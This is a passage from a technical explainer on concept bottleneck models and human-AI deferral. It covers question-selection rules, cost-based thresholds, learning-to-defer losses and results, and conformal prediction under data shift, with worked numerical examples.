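| Warblers | 0.05 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 74.0% | 30.0% | 90.0% |

Compared with asking random questions without averaging, the full method improved the melanoma rate from 8.6% to 72.9% and the flycatcher rate from 46.2% to 84.6%. For flycatchers, the paper also reports 63.5% for averaging with random questions, so about 17 of the 38 percentage points gained came from averaging and 21 from choosing better questions.

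Without any questions, averaging lowered the flycatcher rate from 26.9% to 0%. A front-end model that needs definite concept values must round a probability of 55% to "present". If streaks and veil were both at 55% in the lesion example, rounding would give an output of 0.95 and a diagnosis of melanoma, whereas averaging would give 0.57 and an abstention. Some of the 26.9% may have been decisions that rounding made look more certain than they were. But a developer who adds averaging and has nobody to answer questions may get a system that abstains on every case.

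For warblers, an ordinary classifier without concepts automated 86% of cases, nearly as many as the full method, which asks questions. For skin cancer at $\tau=0.05$, the full method automated no cases, even with a budget of 50%.

A larger budget did not always help either. For flycatchers at $\tau=0.05$, the full method automated 100% of cases with a budget of 10% but 84.6% with a budget of 20%. One possible reason is that the method picks all its questions in advance and doesn't stop when a case is settled. With $\tau=0.3$, finding streaks would settle the lesion at 0.705, but then learning that the veil is absent would bring it back to 0.60. Still, picking questions in advance lets experts work through them in one sitting.

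Chance may also have affected these results. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 52 images for flycatchers and 70 for melanoma. With 52 images, the 95% confidence interval for 84.6% runs from about 72% to 93%. The tests are too small to confirm a selective accuracy of 95%, because one more mistake among 44 decisions would lower it by over two points.

### Other ways to choose the concept

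In newer work from the same group, Skirzyński and colleagues ask about one concept at a time and recompute the output after each answer. They score each concept by

$$\frac{q_k(1-q_k)\,\big|\bar f_{k=1}-\bar f_{k=0}\big|}{\text{cost of asking about }k}.$$

The numerator is half the expected change in the output. Joren and colleagues' procedure subtracts the cost of each question from the budget but ignores it when ranking the concepts, so a slightly more useful question may rank higher even if it costs ten times as much. Leaving out the square also affects the ranking. Suppose one concept has a probability of 50% and its answer would move the output by 0.2, while another has a probability of 5% and its answer would move the output by 0.5. The squared version gives a slightly higher score to the second, which would probably change nothing but might change a lot. The newer version, without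 the square, gives a clearly higher score to the first.

Skirzyński and colleagues use a different rule when the system supports an expert and has to suggest a label every time. They estimate the probability that the answers would change the suggested label, and ask only if it exceeds 20%. On the lesion from the worked example, the rules disagree:

| Rule | Streaks | Veil | Asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
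| Most uncertain concept | 0.21 | 0.21 | either |
| Gain | 0.057 | 0.030 | streaks |
| Expected change at equal cost | 0.109 | 0.080 | streaks |
| Probability of a different label | 0.30 | 0.70 | veil |
| Boundary regret, equal error costs, no abstention | 0.189 | 0.091 | streaks |

The veil is probably absent, and its absence would lower the output from 0.549 to 0.435, just enough to change the label. The new label would be nearly as doubtful as the old one, so the change has little value. Boundary regret accounts for this, and streaks again rank higher.

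Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, chose which concept to ask about by scoring each one on a weighted sum of its uncertainty and its influence on the label, minus the cost of asking. They reported accuracy gains of 5–10% from five questions on photographs of birds and on x-rays of chests and knees. Their measure of influence does not combine well with conceptual safeguards. It compares the current output with the average output after an answer, and these are always equal when the system averages over concept values. The influence term is then zero for every concept, so the score depends only on uncertainty and cost.

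Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several policies for choosing which concept to ask about. On bird photographs, asking about the most uncertain concepts first halved the error after 12 corrections, while asking in random order took 43. On skin images, the best practical policy was to ask about the concept expected to change the predicted label most, although its lead over random order was smaller. Correcting the largest concept errors first did extremely well throughout, but it requires knowing the true concept values beforehand.

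The ranking of the policies depended heavily on the data and the training method. One policy asks about the concept that should most reduce uncertainty about the label. On synthetic data, it did worse than random questions when few classes resembled each other, but it was the best practical policy when many did. It also did worse than random questions on bird photographs when the front-end model was trained on the detector's outputs instead of true concept values.

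Asking about the most uncertain concept worked less well when the inputs were extremely noisy. Shin and colleagues suspect that the detector's uncertainty is only weakly related to its errors in such cases. That would make uncertainty a poor trigger for asking a human, because it would be unreliable when the detector needs the most help.

Shin and colleagues also found that accuracy rose faster when difficult photographs could use questions that easy ones did not need than when every photograph got the same number. Scoring the concepts takes little time compared with getting an answer from a person. On the bird data, a person took about 0.7 seconds to answer, while one run of the front-end model took 0.03 milliseconds, so the 226 runs needed to score all 112 concepts take less than a hundredth of a second.

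Choosing questions for each case seems to work better than asking them in a fixed order. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for traditional Chinese medicine that starts with a photograph of the tongue and a pulse reading, then asks about symptoms. It picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most per unit of cost. For the same total cost, it identified 65.8% of conditions correctly, compared with 59.4% for the best fixed order found using the training cases. The cases and answers were simulated, so the gap might be smaller with real patients if they answer less predictably.

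### Choosing concepts for an agent

For an agent that acts over many steps, relevance can guide the choice of concepts before anyone trains the detector. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* starts from $Q(s,a)$, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Two states are far apart if some action has very different values in them:

$$D(s,s')=\max_a\big|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)\big|.$$

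A controller that receives only concepts cannot distinguish two states with the same concept values. The method therefore looks for a short list of concepts that leaves only similar states indistinguishable and separates at least 75% of the pairs of states with different best actions. In a grid world with a key and a locked door, it kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent was facing. Two simpler methods, one of which picked the concepts that varied the most, kept none of the four.

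If $\varepsilon$ is the largest remaining distance between indistinguishable states, the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in expected reward, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before it. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, this bound is $20{,}000\varepsilon$, which is too weak to be much use in practice.

The gains mentioned earlier, 87% in the grid world and 40% in pole balancing, are relative to other lists of concepts and do not measure the benefit of corrections. In pole balancing, correcting half of the selected concepts raised the agent's reward by only 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. Much of the advantage therefore probably came from starting with a better list. The corrected concepts were also chosen at random, so the results do not show how much the agent would gain if it selected which concepts to ask about at each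 step.

### Setting the threshold from costs

If a full review by a human costs $C_R$ and a wrong decision costs $C_E$, the system should decide alone when its probability of error times $C_E$ is less than $C_R$. This gives

$$\tau=\frac{C_R}{C_E}.$$

If a review costs €100 and a mistake costs €1,000, $\tau$ is 0.1. The rule dates to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. If reviewers also make mistakes, $C_R$ should include the expected cost of those mistakes.

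In medicine, a missed diagnosis and a false alarm are rarely equally bad, so each needs its own threshold. The system answers "no melanoma" when the predicted probability of melanoma is below $C_R/C_{\text{miss}}$ and "melanoma" when it is above $1-C_R/C_{\text{false alarm}}$. If a missed melanoma is 50 times as bad as a human review and a false alarm is ten times as bad, the thresholds are 2% and 90%, and the system hands over the cases in between.

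Asking about a single concept also has a cost. *Value of Information* (2026), which is about agents that can ask their users for clarification, proposes asking only if the expected benefit of the best question exceeds its cost. Suppose that an error on the lesion in the worked example costs 100 and a review costs 10, so that $\tau$ is again 0.1. Two answers settle the case 42% of the time, leaving a 5% risk of error. The expected cost of an error is then 5, compared with 10 for a review, so the two questions save $0.42\times5=2.1$ on average. They are worth asking only if each costs less than 1.05, about a tenth of the cost of a review.

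If the system looked only one question ahead, it would send this lesion straight to a human even if asking took almost no effort, because the first answer alone never removes the need for a review. A system that uses this rule should therefore also evaluate pairs of questions, at least when no single question is worthwhile.

Some concepts take more expertise or time to check than others. Shin and colleagues noticed that the policy based on expected change tended to start with the bird concepts that took people longest to label. Skirzyński and colleagues correct for this by dividing each concept's score by the effort needed to check it. Limiting the number of questions can also help. On their Sudoku benchmark, the standard model saved 82% of the work with up to three checks per deferred board, compared with 75% when people checked every concept.

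## Learning when the human is the better judge

A threshold on the model's confidence sends a human the cases where that confidence is low. This works well if the human is equally good at every case. But doctors and annotators have weaknesses too, and they may do even worse than the model on the images it is likely to get wrong.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer with a medical example. A model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, so it passes such lesions to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. If the doctor is especially good at diagnosing another illness, the model should hand over those cases more often than its own uncertainty would suggest.

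### The optimal rule

If the system acts alone, its expected loss is the probability that the model is wrong. If it asks, its expected loss is the probability that the human is wrong plus the cost of asking. It should therefore defer when

$$P(\text{human right}\mid x)-c\;>\;P(\text{model right}\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the input and $c$ is the cost of asking as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that this rule is optimal when asking is free, and they note that a cost is easy to add. At $c=0.05$, asking 20 questions costs as much as making one mistake.

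Here are invented numbers for two concepts in a skin image, with $c=0.05$:

| Concept | Model right | Human right | Human right, minus cost | Optimal rule | Threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaks | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | keep | ask |
| Bluish-white veil | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.93 | ask | keep |

The model is uncertain about the streaks but should still decide, because the human would probably do worse. It is fairly confident about the veil but should hand it over to the human. The threshold gets both choices wrong. Each policy sends the human one question, but average accuracy is 84% under the optimal rule and 72.5% under the threshold. Moving the threshold does not help, because any threshold high enough to hand over the veil also hands over the streaks.

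If the human has the same probability $h$ of being right on every case, the optimal rule is to defer whenever the model's confidence is below the threshold $h-c$. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer is equivalent to selective prediction in this case. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even thresholds for deferral that include the cost of a review and the expert's error rate.

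The human may also have information that the model lacks. A dermatologist can touch the lesion or ask the patient how long it has been there. Using only the image, the system has to predict when such information will make the human more reliable.

### Training the model and the selector together

In the earlier notation, with $y$ as the true label, learning to defer trains the model $m$ and the selector $s$ (which many papers call a "rejector") to minimise

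$$L=\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\{s=0\}\,\mathbf 1\{m\neq y\}+\mathbf 1\{s=1\}\,(\mathbf 1\{h\neq y\}+c)\big].$$

This is a zero-one loss with a deferral option. Each case adds 1 if whoever decides it is wrong, and each deferral adds $c$.

A simple approach is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the human is right, and compare the two confidences. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models, this leads to the optimal rule. But a small classifier may use much of its capacity on cases that will go to the human anyway. In 200 simulations with linear models, Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training made the team 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than separate training. This gain required a setting under which training did not fit the classifier to the examples that the human got right. With the ordinary setting, joint training only matched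 separate training.

The loss is hard to minimise directly. It counts mistakes, so a small change in the model's parameters usually leaves it unchanged, which gives gradient descent no direction to move in. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved that the problem is hard even for linear models with yes-or-no labels. Even when some linear classifier and linear selector would together make no mistakes, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair whose error is noticeably below 50%, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal.

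The proof uses a human who always answers "no". The team then answers "yes" only when the selector sends the case to the classifier and the classifier outputs "yes". Each condition holds on one side of a flat boundary in the input space, so learning to defer would require finding the overlap of two half-spaces, which was already known to be hard.

Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother substitute for the original. Madras and colleagues weighted the model's loss and the human's loss by the probability of deferring. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of this weighted loss on CIFAR-10, the system learned never to defer, because the classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the human's loss stayed constant.

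Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more class, written $\bot$. If $p_k$ is the network's output for class $k$, the loss on one example is

$$-\log p_y-\mathbf 1\{h=y\}\,\log p_\bot .$$

The first term rewards the network for predicting the true label, and the second rewards it for deferring whenever the human was right. At the minimum, the outputs are proportional to the probability of each label and the probability that the human is right. For the streaks, these probabilities are 0.70 for the more likely answer, 0.30 for the other and 0.60 for the human being right. Dividing each by their sum gives outputs of 0.4375, 0.1875 and 0.375. The more likely answer has the largest output, so the model decides. For the veil, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.15 and 0.98, so deferring has the largest output and the system defers.

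The surrogate is consistent, meaning that the functions that minimise it also minimise the original loss. This holds when minimising over all possible functions, and *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) cautions that such guarantees can be less informative when developers choose from a restricted class, such as linear models. Mozannar and colleagues had already built a synthetic task that a pair of linear models could solve perfectly, but none of the earlier methods they tried found a good pair.

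The "defer" output, $p_\bot$, also needs care when used as a probability. The estimated chance that the human is right is $p_\bot/(1-p_\bot)$, which exceeds 100% whenever $p_\bot$ is above 0.5. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) describes an alternative from Verma and Nalisnick called the one-vs-all loss. It trains a separate yes-or-no output for each label and another for whether the human is right, so no estimate can exceed 100%.

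### Early results

Madras and colleagues tested whether a system could recognise a decision-maker's weaknesses. They used records of criminal defendants and simulated a human who predicted which defendants would reoffend. For defendants below the average age, they reversed 30% of the human's predictions. The system learned to hand over more cases involving older defendants and fewer involving younger ones. The best combinations of model and simulated human were more accurate than either alone, even though the human was less accurate overall than the model.

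Mozannar and Sontag used real human labels from CIFAR-10H, which contains about 50 annotations for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They drew one annotation per image to represent an average annotator and used half the images for training.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annotator alone | 95.2% | 0% |
| Team, separate training | 95.1% | 79% |
| Team, joint training | 96.3% | 52% |

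Joint training produced the most accurate team, but it sent 48% of the images to the human, compared with 21% for separate training. The comparison therefore does not show which method is better for a given amount of human work. The separately trained team was about as accurate as the annotator alone with about a fifth of the work, which many developers would prefer.

### Deferring concepts as well as labels

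Pugnana and colleagues train separate deferring systems for concepts and labels together as one Deferring Concept Bottleneck Model. Each concept detector can output present, absent or defer. The front-end model receives the complete list of concepts, including any values the human supplied, and either predicts the label or defers that to the human too.

For each concept or label $V$, let $v$ be the true value, $h_V$ the human's answer and $\Psi_V(k)$ the negative log-probability that the model gives to output $k$. The penalised loss is

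$$\sum_V\Big[\Psi_V(v)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf 1\{h_V=v\}\,\Psi_V(\bot)+\lambda\,\mathbf 1\{h_V\neq v\}\sum_{k\neq\bot}\Psi_V(k)\Big],$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the cost of deferring. The first term rewards the true value. The second rewards deferring when the human was right, but less so as $\lambda$ grows. The third applies when the human was wrong and moves probability away from "defer" towards the ordinary answers.

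This loss reproduces the optimal rule. Let $H$ be the probability that the human is right and $P$ the probability of the model's best answer. At the minimum, with the standard log-loss, the output for "defer" is proportional to $(1-\lambda)H$ and the output for the best answer to $P+\lambda(1-H)$. "Defer" is larger exactly when

$$H-\lambda>P .$$

With $\lambda=0.05$, the two quantities are 0.57 and 0.72 for the streaks, so the model decides. For the veil, they are 0.931 and 0.851, so the human decides.

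Pugnana and colleagues proved that the total loss is a consistent surrogate for the number of wrong concepts and labels plus $\lambda$ for each deferral. The proof uses the fact that minimising a sum of losses minimises each of them if they depend on separate parameters. It therefore requires developers to train the concept detectors and the front-end model independently, with no parameters shared between detectors. Image detectors usually share most of a network, so the researchers trained an encoder, froze it, and then trained a small separate network for each concept.

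Under these conditions, the loss on the label never reaches the detectors, so a mistake about an irrelevant concept counts as much as one that changes the diagnosis. The system can therefore ask about concepts that have no effect on the decision, a problem that the gain and boundary regret measures avoid. The front-end model also learns from true concept values, so it learns to defer when the concepts don't determine the label, not when the concept estimates are uncertain. The method treats the concepts as independent, and it penalizes deferring on a concept as much as deferring on a label, although Pugnana and colleagues expect concepts to be easier for people to correct.

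### What deferring concepts achieved

The experiments covered three datasets, with a different kind of human in each.

| Dataset | Human on concepts | Human on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | always right | always right |
| CIFAR-10H | always right | real annotations |
| Bird photographs | fallible | always right |

On the synthetic data, the concept-based model and a "black box", a classifier without concepts that could also defer the label, were about equally accurate at moderate costs. At $\lambda=0.05$, the concept-based model decided 30% of the labels itself, compared with 6% for the black box. At $\lambda=0.15$, the shares were 83% and 55%.

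However, these rates count only final labels, and the concept-based model could also ask the human about concepts. The human was always right, so the optimal rule was a threshold on the model's confidence, which was 0.85 when $\lambda=0.15$. The experiment suggests that answers about concepts can replace many full reviews, but it does not test whether the system can recognise a human's weaknesses.

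For CIFAR-10H, the model used 16 concepts that describe broad categories. They cannot fully determine the label, since a deer and a cat, for example, have the same concepts. With free deferral, the results were:

| Model | What it could defer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | concepts and label | 98.4% |
| Black box | label | 94.7% |
| Concept-based, label deferral only | label | 91.9% |
| Concept-based, concept deferral only | concepts | 90.7% |

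The full model decided 82% of the labels itself. A rough calculation can explain these figures. Suppose perfect concepts identify every class except deer and cats, which make up a fifth of the images. Guessing between those two would give 90% accuracy, close to the result without label deferral. Handing both classes to a human who is right 92% of the time would give an automation rate of 80% and an accuracy of $0.8+0.2\times0.92=98.4\%$.

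If this explanation is right, much of the full model's advantage over the black box came from perfect answers about the concepts, which the black box could not request. Real annotators mislabel about 5% of these images, so they would probably get some of the concepts wrong too. When the penalty for deferring was high, at $\lambda=0.5$, the black box did better than the full model, with 87.8% against 82.9%.

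The bird photographs are the most informative test of fallible answers about concepts. Pugnana and colleagues simulated these answers from the certainty that the original annotators had recorded for each concept. When the model could already defer the species, letting it defer concepts too did not improve species accuracy. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, which leaves five or six of the 112 concepts wrong in an average photograph. When the penalty for deferring was low, species accuracy was nearly 100%, but only because the system handed almost every bird to a human who always knew the species.

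If the annotators are rarely better than the detectors, a good selector should seldom ask them, so this result doesn't mean that the method failed. It shows that a developer should measure how accurately people judge the concepts before paying for their answers.

For one photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow, the model deferred five of the 112 concepts to a human at $\lambda=0.1$. These were hard to judge because grass partly covered the bird's underparts, its back was barely visible and the shape of its bill was unclear. The human's answers led the front-end model to the right species instead of the wrong one it would otherwise have chosen. True values for all 112 concepts would have made it more confident, but would have required more than 20 times as many questions. A single example cannot show how often deferring corrects a prediction, but it illustrates how a list of deferred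 concepts lets a person see what the model was uncertain about.

Another concept-based system, *DeCoDe* (2025), either lets the model decide each case, lets the human decide, or combines their answers. Combining is meant for humans whose labels are noisy, since a poor answer can still carry some information. It requires the human to look at the case, so it saves no work compared with deferral.

### When the decision to defer is uncertain

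The selector is also a model, so it can misjudge how accurate the human is. Suppose the records contain 25 images similar to a new one, and the human was right about the veil in 22 of them, or 88%. The 95% confidence interval for the human's accuracy is about 69% to 97%. If the model has an 85% chance of being right and asking the human adds no burden, 25 records are too few to show which of them should decide.

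*Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) addresses this by applying conformal prediction to the selector. When the choice between "defer" and "do not defer" is uncertain, the selector can return a set containing both options instead of having to pick one.

In an earlier workshop version, Fang and Nalisnick built the method on the one-vs-all loss and tested two responses, abstention and consensus prediction, on CIFAR-10. Consensus prediction draws on both the model and the human. The method improved on ordinary learning to defer. In the 2026 version, which covers tasks from image classification to hate speech, using the selector's uncertainty made decisions safer.

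Such gains require more human work. When the system abstains, someone, perhaps a second expert, still has to decide the case. A consensus requires a human answer even for cases the model might have handled alone. Calibrating the selector also requires cases with both a human answer and a true label, and the conformal guarantee again holds only on average over all cases. In a concept-based system, it would make sense to reserve this extra check for the few concepts that can change the decision.

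### Choosing between a threshold and learning to defer

Learning to defer requires both the human's answer and the true label for each case. The two have to come from different sources, because if the human's answers were also used as the true labels, the human would appear to be perfect. For chest x-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of at least three radiologists as the true label and recording the answer of a different radiologist. With 112 concepts, a developer would need 112 pairs of answers and labels for every photograph. A confidence threshold requires true labels for calibration but no human answers.

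Developers can reduce the number of human answers they need. In the CIFAR-10H experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had annotations for only 5,000 of the training images. They trained a model on these to predict when the human would be wrong, then used its predictions for the other 50,000.

The records also have to include cases that the model would normally decide itself. A deployed system collects human answers only for the cases it hands over, so its records cannot show whether the human is better on cases where the model is confident. Sending the human a small random sample of those cases fixes this.

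A trained selector can become outdated when the human changes. In the skin example, it hands over the veil because the dermatologist is right 98% of the time. If a trainee who is right 80% of the time takes over, the model should judge the veil itself, but the selector will still hand it over. Madras and colleagues suggested training on the answers of many people, since their mistakes often follow common patterns. That makes the selector less dependent on one person, but also less able to use that person's strengths.

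*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes an alternative that needs no training, for teams of several experts. If the model's conformal set contains exactly one label, the system accepts it. Otherwise it chooses an expert using records of which labels each expert tends to confuse. When a new expert joins, the developer only has to collect that person's record. But the system doesn't use these records when the set contains a single label, so it can keep a case such as the veil, where the model is fairly confident and the human is much better.

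Changes in workload cause a similar problem. Pugnana and colleagues trained a new model for every value of $\lambda$, so a clinic that suddenly had fewer dermatologists could not raise the penalty for asking them without retraining. Mozannar and colleagues can limit the share of cases that go to the human, but they also set that limit during training. A developer who uses a threshold can change it to reduce the number of questions immediately. If a selector has separate, calibrated probabilities for the human and the model, the developer can likewise change $c$ in the optimal rule without retraining.

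If the images change, for example because of a new camera, a selector trained by learning to defer may give wrong estimates of both the model's and the human's accuracy. The human may still do well on the new images, but the selector has no records of human decisions on them. A confidence threshold depends only on the model's confidence, which can also be wrong.

Higher accuracy can also hide unequal treatment. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets, some of them in African-American English, with a simulated human who was equally accurate on both groups. Harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged as hateful or offensive more often than other harmless tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for the human alone, but 45 points for the team when the system chose between them by comparing separately trained confidence estimates. Joint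 training did not significantly reduce the team's gap. Developers therefore have to check the whole team's errors for each group, even if the human treats the groups almost equally.

For a new system, a threshold is a reasonable starting point, especially if the people who answer are nearly always right. Once there are a few hundred recorded answers per important concept, the developer can check whether learning to defer is worth the effort by comparing the human's accuracy with the model's at each level of the model's confidence. If the human is clearly better wherever the model is uncertain, and no better elsewhere, a learned selector would improve little on the threshold. If people also struggle with the cases the model is uncertain about, handing them those cases wastes their time.

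## Keeping the trigger valid when the data change

Developers set a trigger's threshold, or train a selector, on data they already have. When the data change, the trigger still works only if uncertainty rises on the concepts that the detector now gets wrong. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to uncertainty estimates for neural networks, says that a model's uncertainty should rise when the data shift. The uncertainty of concept detectors rises under some kinds of shift but not others.

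### Noise and blur

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that concept entropy rose on noisy bird photographs, where species predictions also became less accurate. In a version of the task with a quarter of the concepts, corrupting 5% of the pixels cut species accuracy from 74% to 24%. But their entropy comparison pools all concepts, so it does not show that entropy is highest on the concepts the detector gets wrong. A system could use the rise in entropy to decide when to hand the whole photograph to a human, but not to choose which concept to ask about.

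In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) applied ten kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and dead pixels, to the images given to three concept-based models built on CLIP. At the harshest level, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82–91% of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and accuracy fell from 70–75% to 27–35%. Yet in one of the models, DCBM, the entropy of the concept scores changed by less than 0.001.

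This happens because DCBM uses a softmax function, which makes the scores of its 2,048 concepts add up to 1. If all the scores were equal, each would be about 0.00049. In a clean photograph of a cockatoo, the top concept scored only 0.00066, so entropy was already close to its maximum and could barely rise. Dead pixels lowered that concept's score to 0.00058. The front-end model measures each score against its usual spread, here 0.00003, so the drop amounted to almost three standard deviations, and the predicted label changed from cockatoo to egret.

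The two findings are compatible. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector and gives it a separate yes-or-no probability, so noise can push every probability towards 50%. For a model like DCBM, developers need another signal. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the ranking of the concepts but have not tested it as an alarm. A deployed system has no clean copy of the image to compare with, so an operator would have to track something like how often each concept ranks first over a day.

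Developers can also find out in advance which concepts are fragile, by corrupting their own images and measuring how far each concept's score moves on average:

$$d_k=\text{average of }\big|a_k(\text{corrupted image})-a_k(\text{clean image})\big| .$$

When Zhang and colleagues removed the most fragile concepts and retrained the front-end model, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on birds. Removing the same number of concepts at random never helped.

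Noise damages the whole image, but if only the evidence for one concept disappears, uncertainty may not rise at all. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) blurred the body part that a concept refers to, again in a concept embedding model. The concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than when they blurred a random area, although the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. A drop of that size would lower an estimate of 95% to about 92%, which is too small a change to set off most triggers.

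### A concept value that is missing from the list

In the cartoon-robot test by Skirzyński and colleagues, some foot types were missing from the concept list. Human corrections could not make up for this, because the correct answer to every question about these feet was "no". When the list contained the concepts that determined the robot's type, accuracy on robots with these feet after full correction was 91% instead of 77%.

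Skirzyński and colleagues did not report the detector's uncertainty on these robots, but there is little reason to expect it to rise. A good detector would give each of the six listed foot types a probability near zero. That counts as near certainty, so in this situation a better detector makes the trigger less likely to fire.

When the listed values exclude each other and one should always apply, it can help to check that their probabilities add up to about 1. If all six foot types have a probability of 2%, each has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, but the probabilities add up to 0.12, which shows that something is missing. The check fails if the detector assigns the unfamiliar foot to the most similar listed type, and it does not work for a concept that stands alone, such as "streaks".

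### Correlations that no longer hold

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 bird images, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Volunteers recognised the new attribute 94% of the time, compared with 46% for the best concept-based model. A standard concept bottleneck model, which classified 96% of the same kinds of concepts correctly on ordinary photographs, recognised 41% of the new attributes and still predicted the old one in 48% of the images. For the blue jay with the yellow crown, it predicted the usual blue-jay concepts, including a blue crown.

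The concept labels explain part of this. Saralajew and colleagues found that the labels shared by all photographs of a species match what an annotator saw in the individual photograph only about 82% of the time. A detector that agrees with the shared labels much more often than that must be using cues to the species. Even when the researchers restricted a detector to small patches of the image, it mostly used the head as evidence for concepts about the body, wings and tail. Labels for each photograph reduced this reliance on other body parts. In the SUB test, such labels also made the standard model report the old attribute less often (26%, down from 48%), but it recognised the new one in only 33% of images, down from 41%.

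*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a similar failure with handwritten digits. All odd digits were green in training and all even digits were green in the test. Every model relied on the link between colour and parity from training, including one designed to resist such links.

Bader and colleagues report accuracy but not confidence, so their test does not show how many of these errors a trigger would have caught. More direct evidence comes from models with reasoning shortcuts. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) showed that such models are overconfident about their concepts, and in 2026 Bortolotti and colleagues still described the models' concept predictions as confident but wrong.

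The earlier example, in which a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, shows where the confidence comes from. The training data fit both the correct reading and one that swaps the two concepts. A detector that reflected this ambiguity would give each concept a probability of 50%. But most models treat concepts as independent, so these probabilities imply a 25% chance that neither is present and a 75% chance that the car should stop. Training penalises this because the car should certainly stop. The detector can avoid the penalty by being confident in one reading, but the data don't favour the correct one.

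BEARS is an ensemble whose training pushes its members towards different readings. If half of them output "pedestrian" and half "red light", the average for each concept is 50% and the trigger fires. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) lists two later alternatives: a training term that rewards spreading probability evenly over the readings that fit the data, and a detector that predicts the concepts jointly. These methods are suited to models that learn concepts from the final label. They are less likely to help when the concept labels support the false link, for example when every training image with wings has a blue background.

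There is no direct evidence on whether the trigger stays valid when the dynamics change. In the robot tag experiment, the detector's errors grew on the real robots, but nobody examined its confidence.

### Why conformal guarantees lapse

A conformal set does not need the detector to notice the change, but its guarantee needs exchangeability. Cases $z_1,\dots,z_{n+1}$, where the last is the new one, are exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely:

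$$P(z_1,\dots,z_{n+1})=P(z_{\pi(1)},\dots,z_{\pi(n+1)})\quad\text{for every reordering }\pi .$$

The guarantee needs only one assumption about the data, according to the theorem in *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025), and independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy it. If the calibration images were taken in daylight and the new image at night, the new image's score is more likely to rank near the top, above the threshold. When it does, the set misses the true value.

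An overall average can hide this failure. Suppose that 10% of cases come from a new condition in which set coverage is 40%, while it stays at 90% for the rest. The total is

$$0.9\times0.90+0.1\times0.40=85\% .$$

If set coverage is 90% in familiar conditions and a new condition supplies a tenth of the cases, total coverage would still be 81% even if every set in the new condition were wrong. With 100 labelled cases, chance alone moves the observed figure by about three percentage points in either direction, so a result of 85% would cause little concern. Ten labelled cases from the new condition would be much more informative. Four or more misses would occur in about 1% of such samples if coverage there were still 90%, but in about 95% if it had fallen to 40%. Operators should therefore record set coverage separately for each camera, site and time of day.

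### Reweighting the calibration cases

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data. The weight is the likelihood ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

which is 5 if inputs like $x$ are five times as common as before. For a new input $x$, the threshold is the smallest score $t$ for which

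$$\sum_{i:\,s_i\le t} w(x_i)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)+w(x)\Big).$$

If no score satisfies this, the set contains every value.

Suppose that 90 of 100 calibration images show day and 10 show night, but half of the new images show night. The detector is worse at night, so the night images have the ten highest scores. At an error level of 0.1, the ordinary threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is the lowest of the ten night scores. A new night image has only a 1 in 11 chance of scoring that low, so set coverage is about 9% at night, nearly 100% by day and about 55% overall.

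The weights are $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ for day and $0.5/0.1=5$ for night. The threshold can now leave out only one night image, which raises set coverage at night to $9/11\approx82\%$ and total coverage to 91%. The guarantee holds again, but only on average, and coverage at night is still below 90%. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size from 100 images to about 36, by the usual formula $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$.

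The likelihood ratio is usually unknown, but developers can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an image a probability $r$ of being new, the image's weight is $r/(1-r)$. This method needs no concept labels from the new setting.

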